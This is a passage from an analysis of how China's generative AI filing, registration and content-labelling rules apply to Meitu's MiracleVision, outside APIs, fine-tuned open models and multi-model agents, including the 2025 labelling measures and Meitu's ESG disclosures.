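Meitu says outside APIs account for a mid-single-digit percentage of its cost of sales, which would be around RMB 50 million in 2025. It attributes the "vast majority" of user outputs to its specialised in-house models and fine-tuned open models. Meitu had largely finished training MiracleVision's foundational capabilities in 2024, but Meitu's 2026 festival announcement (2026) still describes the model as underpinning its entire product system.

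The filing question depends on where the pictures come from. The table applies to services that are open to the mainland public and meet the public-opinion test.

| Model behind the result | Likely procedure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| MiracleVision | Large-model filing | Which later versions require a change to the filing or another review |
| Outside model that has passed the filing | Generative AI registration | How far Meitu can adapt the service and still use the lighter procedure |
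| Outside model that has not passed the filing | Registration is unavailable | Whether Meitu offers such a model in mainland China |
| Open model fine-tuned by Meitu | Probably the large-model filing | Whether registration is enough if the original model has already passed |

Fine-tuned open models are the hardest case, and apparently an important one for Meitu. The Guangzhou guide doesn't mention them. A company that downloads a model, trains it further and runs it on its own servers is doing more than "directly calling" a filed model. It also has its own training data, which the security assessment examines. Those facts favour a full filing. But the guide allows a service to call a filed model by means other than an API, so a company that had changed the model very little could argue for registration.

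A product that uses a filed model may still not qualify for the lighter procedure. Mercedes-Benz's assistant uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, but went through the national filing. Beijing's announcement doesn't include a reason. Mercedes-Benz may have adapted the model enough for officials to treat it as a new one, or it may have chosen the heavier route. Meitu therefore cannot safely assume that every product built on an outside model needs only a registration.

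An agent adds another difficulty, because Article 17 regulates services, while the lighter registration depends on which model a service calls. An agent might send two consecutive requests to different models, only one of which is Meitu's, and MiracleVision's filing would not obviously cover both. Meitu could register or file the agent as a separate service, but neither the Measures nor the Guangzhou guide explains how to treat an agent that switches between models.

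Displaying the numbers could be awkward too. The Guangzhou guide says companies *may* display a large-model filing or launch number prominently. According to the newswire 智通財經 (2025), Beijing's notice of 31 December 2025 says launched apps and functions *should* publish the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product's information page. An agent following that notice would presumably have to list every model it might select. Meitu is based in Fujian, so Beijing's notice does not establish what Fujian's provincial office requires.

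Meitu has more freedom abroad, where more than a third of its users are. The Interim Measures cover services for the mainland public, so Meitu could offer foreign users an outside model that has no Chinese filing. Wu's statement doesn't name the outside models or the countries where Meitu uses them.

### Labels, whichever model made the picture

Labelling is simpler in this respect because the service provider bears the duty. Article 12 of the Interim Measures initially relied on the deep synthesis rules for labels on images and video. Zou and Zhang describe what followed: a voluntary technical guide in August 2023, then a draft regulation and a draft mandatory standard in September 2024. The final Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*) took effect in September 2025.

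These measures are much more specific about the technical mark. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou, a service must add a visible label and also embed metadata in the file, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The metadata could connect a picture to Meitu after the user had posted it elsewhere, unless someone had removed it. If Meitu used an outside API to make the picture, it would still be the provider dealing with the user, so it could not leave labelling entirely to the model's developer.

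Xie, Ren and Zhou explain that under the 2025 measures, app stores also check whether a submitted app has AI generation functions and whether its labels are complete. An app with a valid filing number could therefore still have problems at submission if its labels are incomplete.

The environmental, social and governance (ESG) report in Meitu's 2025 annual report names the company as one of the organisations that drafted GB 45438-2025, the accompanying national standard on labelling methods. The report's list of governance achievements for the year includes visible "AI Generated" watermarks, metadata labels and a new AI Ethics Committee, but does not mention any algorithm filing, large-model filing or generative AI registration.
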